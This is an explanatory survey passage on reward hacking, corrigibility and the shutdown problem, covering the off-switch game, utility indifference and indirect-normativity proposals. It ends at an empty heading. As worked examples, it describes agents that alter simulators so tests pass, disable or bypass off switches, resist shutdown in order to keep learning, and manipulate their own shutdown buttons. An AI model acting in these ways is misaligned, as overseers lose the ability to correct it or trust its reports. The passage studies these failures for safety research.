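A true reward function and its proxy are hackable if some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. Otherwise they are unhackable, which is trivially the case when one function assigns every policy the same value or when both rank all policies in the same order.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, while another cleans the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9. The proxy scores the first policy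 at 1 and the second at 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

In every environment, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank every policy in the same order. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change to the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy.

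If the robot is restricted to a finite list of policies, any true reward function has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that does not rank the policies identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition on how often the policies take each action. When each policy's action frequencies are plotted as a point, the points must not all lie on one line. If they did, every reward function would rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equally. Even with this condition, an unhackable proxy can differ from the true reward on two policies only if one of the functions ranks them equally. Language models have stochastic policies, so their designers cannot easily rely on the result for finite lists.

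Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, no matter how small the loss or how unlikely training is to find the pair. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that this is too restrictive, and that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from functions unrelated to the true reward. Their objection seems right for anyone who wants to know whether a particular proxy is good enough.

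A small error in a reward function can have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can wait at a stepping stone or go on to a final goal worth a large reward, M. After reaching the goal, it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy reward function mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for being at the stepping stone, the agent gets its highest average reward by staying there forever.

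### How much a designer would have to say

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain to avoid disaster. In their model, the true reward function gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward function in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both functions are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them.

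They define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below some threshold V, which lies between two benchmarks. The first is the expected true reward from the best policy an agent could choose while knowing nothing about the goal or the environment. Such a policy is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is the expected true reward when a very capable agent optimises the best goal anyone could choose without information about the true one. They suppose that this second benchmark is close to zero and far below the first, because such an agent might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary goal.

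Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward, in bits, that a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × [V log(V/v) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − v))].

Here v is the second benchmark plus half the standard deviation of the reward it yields. The expression in square brackets grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and roughly measures how much the designer must specify to pick one out. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these chances. Because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, the proxy must in effect pick out about 1/p acceptable ones.

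Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. To illustrate the resulting danger, they describe an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and pursues a proxy goal based on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A designer could forbid either trick after thinking of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

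The size of the bound depends on quantities that nobody has measured. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The terabytes come from describing one outcome in full, but the theorem requires only enough information to find some acceptable outcome, which could be much less if acceptable outcomes are fairly common.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer one outcome's reward from another's, and that an outcome's reward is unrelated to whether the agent can reach it. A second version relaxes the first assumption by putting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays large, but they consider a case where all the members of a group are equally reachable in any given environment. A broad group, such as all the ways of keeping the lights on safely,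 might contain something reachable in almost every environment, in which case 1/p would be close to 1. Models that have learned about human values from text can also generalise between outcomes to some extent, so the independence assumption looks too pessimistic for them, though it is still unclear whether they generalise well enough under strong optimisation.

### Limits on value, capability and action

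The remedy that Marklund and colleagues derive is to limit how capable the agent is. Start with P₀, a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The agent then chooses the distribution P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P₀),

where D measures how far P has moved from P₀, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ together do better than the uninformed policies, provided that those policies are not all equally good in practice. They call this Goldilocks' law. It is an existence result, so it gives the designer no way to find the right λ and does not promise a large gain. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early.

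In the three-good example, a system that cannot raise each named good above about 5.46 units would leave people better off than they were at the start. But nobody can find that level from the proxy alone, because it depends on the good the proxy leaves out. A more capable successor with the same goal might exceed that level.

Another way to limit the damage is to put a lower bound on true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad depends on true value being able to fall without limit. If each logarithm in the example is replaced with x/(1 + x), which stays between 0 and 1, true value rises from 2.22 to 2.40, then falls to 2.19 and 1.88, but never drops below 1.71. The system still ends up doing harm, but the harm is limited. The 2026 model has bounded rewards and still produces catastrophes, because any result below its threshold counts as a catastrophe.

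The theorem's assumption about shared resources may matter more in practice. It requires that more well-being always leaves less room for everything else, which excludes cases where well-being helps produce what the system optimises. For example, if unhappy users leave a website, a system that optimises advertising revenue has some reason to protect users' well-being.

Designers could also give a system rules about its actions instead of a ranking of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives deontological, and their theorem does not cover them. Training a system to imitate people is one example. But much of the hoped-for benefit of very capable AI would come from things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and a designer can reward a cure without knowing the steps. Rules can also be incomplete, and a scorer may not enforce them, as happened in the July incident.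 The result on hackability applies to rewards for actions as well as for situations, so writing a rule into the reward function does not avoid it.

### Optimising less hard

Another reply is to keep the imperfect goal but have the system pursue it less intensely. Bostrom suggested a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that this may change nothing. If a system must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan may well meet the requirement.

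Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, draws on a base distribution γ over actions, for instance how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantiliser sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what remains in proportion to γ. An action a that makes the cut therefore has probability γ(a)/q, and all others have probability zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any hidden cost c that is never negative,

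expected c under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected c under γ.

Suppose one in every 100,000 ordinary actions would be disastrous in a way the stated goal leaves out. A maximiser might choose such an action every time. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 1,000 choices. If designers know nothing about the hidden harm except that its average is low under the base distribution, no other method gets more expected utility with the same limit on expected harm. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason for trusting the base distribution: people may forget to mention some possible failures, but they should remember to mention mistakes they often make themselves.

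The guarantee weakens when the system makes many choices. With q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of two actions can become 100 times as likely as under γ, and a sequence of ten can become ten billion times as likely. The system could avoid this by choosing a whole plan at once, but the designers would then need a safe base distribution over plans.

According to Taylor and colleagues, the main difficulty is finding that distribution. A random draw from it must be safe, yet a random draw from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. This may be possible for ordinary work. But if only one in a billion of the plans people might produce would cure a cancer, q must be about one in a billion for the quantiliser to succeed reliably. The bound then allows a billion times the ordinary risk.

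## Learning goals from people and accepting correction

A designer who cannot write down everything that matters can try to build a system that learns it from people. One established method, inverse reinforcement learning, reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and inferring the reward function it serves. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of aerobatic helicopters. Researchers built a model of flight with a few unknown values, and a program inferred those values from a skilled pilot's flying, then flew the helicopter itself.

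Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the program has to assume something about how people choose. A common assumption is that they are noisily rational, meaning the probability of each choice is proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose a program starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that tea is worth 2 more than coffee to someone, or that coffee is worth 2 more than tea. Under the first hypothesis, she picks tea with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. After seeing her choose tea once, the program gives that hypothesis a probability of 88%, and after seeing it twice, 98%. Occasional slips matter little over many observations, but if she prefers tea and keeps choosing coffee because nobody told her that the machine also makes tea, the program assigns a higher and higher probability to the wrong hypothesis.

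### A shared goal that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two problems with inferring a person's reward function and giving it to a robot. First, the robot would adopt the person's goals as its own. After watching someone make coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. Second, the method assumes the person acts as efficiently as she would alone, which rules out teaching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee will slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

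They replaced this plan with a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. In each round, the person and the robot both see the state of the world and choose an action. The reward depends on the state, both actions, and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both players receive the same reward. The robot's objective is therefore always to get the person as much reward as possible, and finding out θ helps it do so.

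In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind, so it cannot just imitate her. If θ is 0.49, staples are slightly better, and a person who ignored the robot would make two of them, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she much prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. One of each is the better choice when 92θ and 92(1 − θ) are both less than 51, which means θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

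Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea on a simulated robot moving around a grid, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In the first half of each run, a simulated human demonstrator steered the robot. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and acted alone. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an "instructive" one also visited other good areas. The robot did better on all three measures after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, whether the reward depended on 3 or 10 features of the grid. Because the demonstrators were simulated, the experiment did not test whether people would teach this way.

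The game is also easier to solve than most games with hidden information, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. A solution needs to track only the state of the world and the robot's beliefs about θ. But it assumes that the two players have agreed on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible with real people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that this matters because what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. In the office example, one of each means that θ is exactly 0.5 if the person is ignoring the robot, but only that it is somewhere near 0.5 if she is teaching. A robot that misjudges which she is doing will draw the wrong conclusion, even if it sees her action clearly.

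### The off-switch game

Assistance games attracted interest in AI safety partly because they seemed to give a machine a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied this in a very small game, in which a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

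A perfectly rational person allows the action if its value to her is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. Because the robot's only aim is to benefit her, waiting for her decision is never worse for it than its other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, since she will block a bad action.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the person judges wrongly with probability *e*. The values are:

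- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- deferring: 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

The robot defers only if *e* is below 1/3. Above that, it expects the person to do more harm by stopping good actions and allowing bad ones than good by stopping bad ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is

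σ² × (average sensitivity of the person's decision to the value) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules its best guess).

Sensitivity here is how quickly the chance that she allows the action rises with the action's value. The second term is the value lost by deferring if the robot were switched off at random. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when the person has better judgement. Sometimes the robot should not defer at all. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

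In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result for a robot that estimates a person's preferences with a machine-learning model. If the person is fallible, the robot keeps its off switch only if the model represents its own uncertainty. A robot whose model produces a single confident estimate may therefore disable the switch. This version assumes that the robot and the person start with the same beliefs about what people want, which the paper describes as unlikely in real applications.

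The original game also supposes that the person knows everything relevant about the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption, and a robot may then have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a robot knows whether a software update has passed its tests, and the person knows whether customers are using the system. Neither can tell the other. The four cases are equally likely, and installing the update has these values:

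| | Quiet hours | Busy hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tested update | 10 | 4 |
| Untested update | 4 | −20 |

If the robot always asks, the person refuses during busy hours, because the average of 4 and −20 is negative, and the two of them get 3.5 on average. If it installs tested updates without asking and asks only about untested ones, they get 4.5. The robot bypasses her because it knows something she does not. If it could show her the test results, asking would do just as well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* warns that the payoff in such a model may leave out some of what the person cares about, so a robot that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff is still a concern. Designers may have to accept a lower payoff to get more deference.

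### Fully updated deference

In the earlier example, the robot was 80% sure that its action was good. If it learns more about the person and becomes 99% sure, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. It now defers only if she makes mistakes less than about 2% of the time. A robot that was completely certain would defer only to somebody who never made mistakes. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right goal, since a person who stops it is probably making a mistake, but people most need the switch when a robot is confident and wrong.

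Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a more general objection. It describes a machine that considers three possible utility functions and starts to pursue the first. When its programmers reach for the off switch, it infers that the first was wrong, which leaves two equally likely candidates. Suppose the best outcome for each candidate scores 100 on that candidate and 0 on the other, while a compromise scores 50 on both. If people know which candidate is right and could achieve a score of 60 on it by themselves, the machine does best to let them switch it off.

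But it can also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. Even if the study reduces the payoff by 5, this option is worth 95. A machine that expects to learn later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now. The off-switch game leaves this option out because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation and say that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

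A machine has a reason to defer to people only if it believes that they will act well according to the right goal. If their behaviour reflects that goal, the machine can learn the goal by watching them. To remove that option, a designer might make the machine believe that it can't learn the goal this way, but that would also remove its reason to defer.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with a machine whose flawed learning process makes it want to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut it down and point out that it still doesn't know the colour. It asks them, they tell it red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The machine was uncertain only about the colour, so asking people didn't correct its mistaken goal of making paperclips. Such a machine would also resist changes to its learning rule, for the same reasons a machine with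 a fixed goal resists changes to that goal.

Stuart Russell, who helped to develop both games and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, answers this objection by arguing that finding a rule for learning human values is much more tractable than finding the values directly. To get the square root of a trillion-digit number, for example, people would write an algorithm and prove it correct rather than guess the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning rule is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but he replies that a machine with an incorrect rule will learn the wrong goal and still have no reason to let anyone stop it.

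Russell also maintains that the machine would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. Astral Codex Ten reports his view that the machine starts with weak assumptions about what people want and only gradually converges on an answer. Whether this reply succeeds depends on those assumptions. If they give some probability to the true goal, and the machine has a roughly correct model of how people's behaviour relates to that goal, then protests are useful evidence and the machine has reason to defer about whatever it has not yet learned. If they exclude the true goal, further evidence can only move probability from one wrong goal to another. For example, a machine whose assumptions allow only for people wanting red or blue paperclips cannot conclude that they want neither. Russell's reply is therefore strongest while the machine is still learning by a sound rule,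 and the objection is strongest when that rule is wrong.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Writing a sound rule is difficult because behaviour reflects both what people want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the policy *p*(*R*) must infer both *p* and *R*.

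Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward function *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces the observed behaviour. Suppose Ben leaves home at 8:30 every morning, which gets him to work on time in dry weather but late when it rains. The table gives five explanations for his behaviour and what a helpful machine would do if it believed each one.

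| What Ben wants | How he chooses | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| To be on time | Sensibly, except that he forgets about rain | Wake him earlier when it rains |
| To leave at 8:30, for its own sake | Perfectly | Make sure he leaves at 8:30 |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit | Anything at all |
| Not to leave at 8:30 | He always picks the worst option | Stop him from leaving at 8:30 |
| To be late | As in the first row, but aiming at the opposite of what he wants | Make him late every day |

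More observation would not help, because all five explanations predict the same behaviour in all weather. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, then for any policy the machine follows, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

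When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can recover the behaviour from any explanation by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The explanations in the second, third and fourth rows need only the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fifth is the first with two minus signs added, so it's about as simple as the first.

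They argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the degenerate ones, but they do not prove it. To pick it out, an observer must know which parts of someone's behaviour are mistakes, and people's judgements about this vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

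A machine therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Noisy rationality is one, but it is too strong because it rules out systematic bias. Researchers can instead model particular biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, or start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the errors that people make. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share some suitable assumptions.

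Looking at how a person reasons can also help identify what the person wants. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and calculate that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that his hand is better. Her call fits either goal, but an observer who could read her thought process could tell whether she was working out the odds from her cards or studying Bob. This would work only if the observer knew what the parts of that process referred to.

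Language gives a machine another source of evidence, since Ben can say that he forgot about the rain. But speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it unless the machine assumes that people mostly mean what they say about their goals. That assumption seems fairly safe for a commuter, but less safe where people misunderstand their own motives or where the machine can influence what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine serving an irrational person's preferences has an incentive to take decisions away from her, since it could often satisfy those preferences better than she does.

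### The shutdown problem and utility indifference

If developers cannot be sure that a machine will learn the right goal, they might instead make it accept correction whatever it has learned. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study this through a shutdown button. They want a utility function under which the agent:

- shuts down if somebody presses the button;
- has no incentive to prevent this;
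- has no incentive to cause it;
- builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It has one utility function, U_N, for normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. A simple design has the agent use U_N when the button is unpressed and U_S when it is pressed. If the reward for shutdown is too small, the agent will accept some loss to keep people away from the button, and if it is too large, the agent may behave badly on purpose so that they press it.

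Utility indifference tries to balance the two exactly. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with an AI wired to explosives and a person holding the detonator. An AI that valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding would have no reason to seize the detonator. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the agent receives a correction *f* on top of U_S whenever somebody presses the button. For each first action *a*,

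*f*(*a*) = expected U_N if the button is unpressed − expected U_S if it is pressed.

Suppose the agent expects a score of 100 from its work if nobody presses the button and 10 from shutting down if somebody does. The correction *f* adds 90 to the second score, so the agent expects 100 in both cases and won't give up any of its score to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when told to, because *f* is fixed by then and shutting down still scores best.

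The correction *f* also offsets any utility the agent would lose by damaging its own shutdown. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery and can save a little work by leaving out the emergency stop. This raises expected U_N from 100 to 101 but lowers expected U_S from 10 to −1,000, because the machinery would keep running after a shutdown command. The correction rises to 1,101, so the agent expects 101 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it leaves out the stop.

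In the second failure, the agent arranges for its own button to be pressed when it has bad luck. Imagine that normal work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that doesn't interfere expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so expected U_N given an unpressed button is 10. The correction raises the value of the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Armstrong had advised tying indifference to an event like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. The probability that people press a button isn't fixed in this way, because the agent can influence it.

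Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the second problem, but they see the first as central to the method. They also point out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent that has started constructing a building, because stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby.

### Building correction in

Later researchers have tried to meet the five requirements or to change them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes agents that satisfy all five and a sixth that the paper adds. But it also discusses an agent that provably satisfies the requirements and is still less open to correction than people would like, so the list is incomplete. *Human Control* (2023) judges an agent by results, and counts a shutdown problem as solved if the person's expected utility is not negative. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) abandons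 the third requirement and gives the machine the final goal of being shut down. A machine that escaped people's control would then press its own shutdown button. The main objection is that a machine without access to the button might threaten or manipulate people into pressing it, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has asked which features of an agent's preferences lead it to interfere with a shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his 2024 result for an agent that can press the button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. The result assumes, among other conditions, that the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it does not care whether it has interfered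 with the button, apart from the consequences. Such an agent does whatever leads to the prospects it prefers, so it prevents the shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by continuing to run.

Thornley's proposed remedy is to give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between being shut down at one time and at another. It would still prefer writing three reports before a Tuesday shutdown to writing two, but it would have no preference between writing three before a Tuesday shutdown and ten before a Friday one. This differs from indifference because an indifferent agent would choose Friday if somebody added even a small bonus to that option. An agent with no preference can still lack one after the bonus is added, so it has less reason to give something up to delay shutdown. The proposal also needs a rule for gambles, because most real actions change the probabilities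 of many possible shutdown times at once.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies this idea to assistance games. In its game, a person sends a robot a shutdown instruction together with her preferences about its actions, and the robot can defer to her, block the shutdown or cause it. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one thing can make up for the loss of another, so an agent could rank obedience above every possible success at its task.

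The most detailed ranking of this kind is in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), which replaces a single reward with five utility functions. From highest to lowest priority, they cover deference to people, preserving people's access to the off switch, truthfulness, having little impact on the world, and the task, whose reward is bounded. Large gaps between the weights keep the lower-ranked functions from outweighing the higher ones. Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in one round of the partially observable off-switch game. A second theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create other agents, the setting where utility indifference failed. Even if the agent learns the five functions with small errors and plans slightly imperfectly, the probability that it violates a safety property stays below a definite limit.

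Choosing the size of the gaps involves a trade-off. If the task can yield at most 1 and the penalty for disobedience is 100, the agent would never choose an action that was certain to be disobedient. But a one in 100,000 chance of disobedience carries an expected penalty of only 0.001, so the agent would accept that chance for a slightly better result. An infinite gap would prevent this, but the agent might then use all its resources to reduce ever smaller risks. Soares and colleagues raised the same worry about an agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs".

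Nayebi's theorems apply only to an agent that chooses its actions by these five functions, and developers do not yet know how to ensure that a trained network does this. It is also unknown whether the errors in the learned functions would stay small in situations unlike those in training. The proofs do not cover an agent that an attacker has altered. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever stop being corrigible, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the provably impossible task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. A computer can efficiently check whether an agent will stay corrigible over a fixed, finite period, so an agent in continuous use would presumably need a new check for each period.

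## Goals defined by judgements people have not yet made

A machine that learned exactly what people want today might still have the wrong goal. People are mistaken about some facts and undecided about many moral questions, and a very capable system could propose plans that nobody can judge. A shutdown button is not much help against such plans, because the person holding it would not know whether to press it.

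Indirect normativity defines a system's goal as whatever a specified process of reflection would conclude. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In a post republished as Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano supposes that some utility function describes his preferences, but he does not know it and doubts that it has a simple specification. He can still define the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Designers using this approach don't need to know what the process would conclude when they switch the system on, but they need to specify the process correctly.

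### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind. It begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Somebody who hands him box A respects his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better, which is box B.

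Fred's volition is harder to determine when the question is what code a superintelligent machine should have. He would need years of education to answer, and the code he wrote would depend on what he learned. But some of his present wishes still apply. He would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he does not know what a paperclip is.

Yudkowsky proposes that the machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The condition about character can exclude wishes that more knowledge alone would not. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others. The machine models Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky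 would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition. The model must also have people grow up together, since someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would not turn out like anyone we know.

Three measures describe how far the machine can rely on such a prediction:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he did not.
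- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the present Fred.

The machine acts where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many of them agree strongly and few strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The machine also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with it, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. When the predictions become too chaotic, the machine leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, or it shuts down.

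Yudkowsky meant all this only as a starting procedure. It would be used, among other things, to work out what procedure humanity's extrapolated volition would choose to replace it, so the programmers need to design it well enough to answer that question but can be wrong about a lot else. He would extrapolate humanity as a whole for the same reason. A collective procedure could still result in each person getting a separate wish, but a procedure that started with separate wishes would provide no way to reconsider the rules by which they interact. He also worries that an infant extrapolated alone might never want to become an adult human, because that expectation comes from its genes and its parents and is not in its mind at six months.

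Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky changed part of it. He decided that his rules about coherence and influence described a pleasant society to live in, and might not belong in the starting procedure because they could make later improvements too hard to agree on. These were his most concrete rules for handling disagreement. He also calls the three measures ad hoc, and describes the central calculation in the essay as "something complicated".

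A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, defines the target as what existing people would want if they knew everything the machine knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. The machine would act only to the extent that most of them would want the same thing. The page recommends this target only to designers who are extremely confident that they can align a system on complicated goals, which rules it out for any early system.

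### One person with plenty of time

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines an AI system's goal as whatever a modelled person would eventually decide on in a hypothetical setting. The designers record what a real person perceives and how she responds, and define the model mathematically as the simplest one that fits the record. In the hypothetical setting, the modelled person has an extremely powerful computer and can think for as long as she likes.

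The definition specifies an answer even if nobody runs the simulation, just as "the trillionth prime number" specifies a number nobody has to calculate, and the system acts on its best estimate of that answer. Small errors in the model may not matter much. The simulated person does not have to know every human value if she remembers to find out what people want, for instance by recommending that the system ask them. Christiano did not think this was an adequate solution to the control of AI, but he claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible if a system pursued it without restrictions.

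Using the "simplest model" of a person creates two problems. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already pointed out that if the universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will essentially be that description, and the designers will learn nothing specific to that person. A similar problem arises if somebody with far greater resources is simulating her. The simplest model might then describe the simulation, and whoever runs it could change her answers once they start to matter.

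### A question that nobody really asked

Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson of Orthogonal, a small alignment research group, tried to avoid modelling the person separately from her surroundings. In their proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a computer file in the actual world contains a question, and a person later produces an answer. The system's goal depends on what she would have answered if the file had contained a different question and everything else at that moment had been the same.

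Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, write this out as mathematics. In outline:

1. Consider every possible computable universe, with more weight on those that have simpler starting states.
2. In each one, look for pairs of programs *f* and *g*. Program *f* splits a state of the world ω into the contents of the file and everything else. Program *g* puts the two back together with a new text in the file, which gives a changed world ω′.
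3. Favour pairs that are simple and fast and that change little else. Apart from simplicity, the weight of a pair is the overlap between the pasts of ω and ω′, divided by the number of computing steps that *f* and *g* take, averaged over possible new texts.
4. Put in a question such as "return a good scoring of actions" and look for the answer in the changed world's future.
5. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives every available action a score between 0 and 1.
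6. Combine the scores from all the hypotheses about where the file is. The system chooses the action that it expects to score best.

The answer can contain further questions to the same procedure, so a person with little time can hand parts of the work to hypothetical versions of herself. As in the 2012 proposal, the system only makes informed guesses about the result and never carries out the whole calculation.

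Leake and Persson believe that most of the critical details are in place, but they mark the rule for combining scores with a symbol meaning "maybe define this way". The rule could be a plain average or a bargaining rule intended to make threats less effective. The human part is even less defined. The formula identifies an answer precisely, but the quality of that answer depends on what the person does when she opens the file.

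### Starting from the preferences people have

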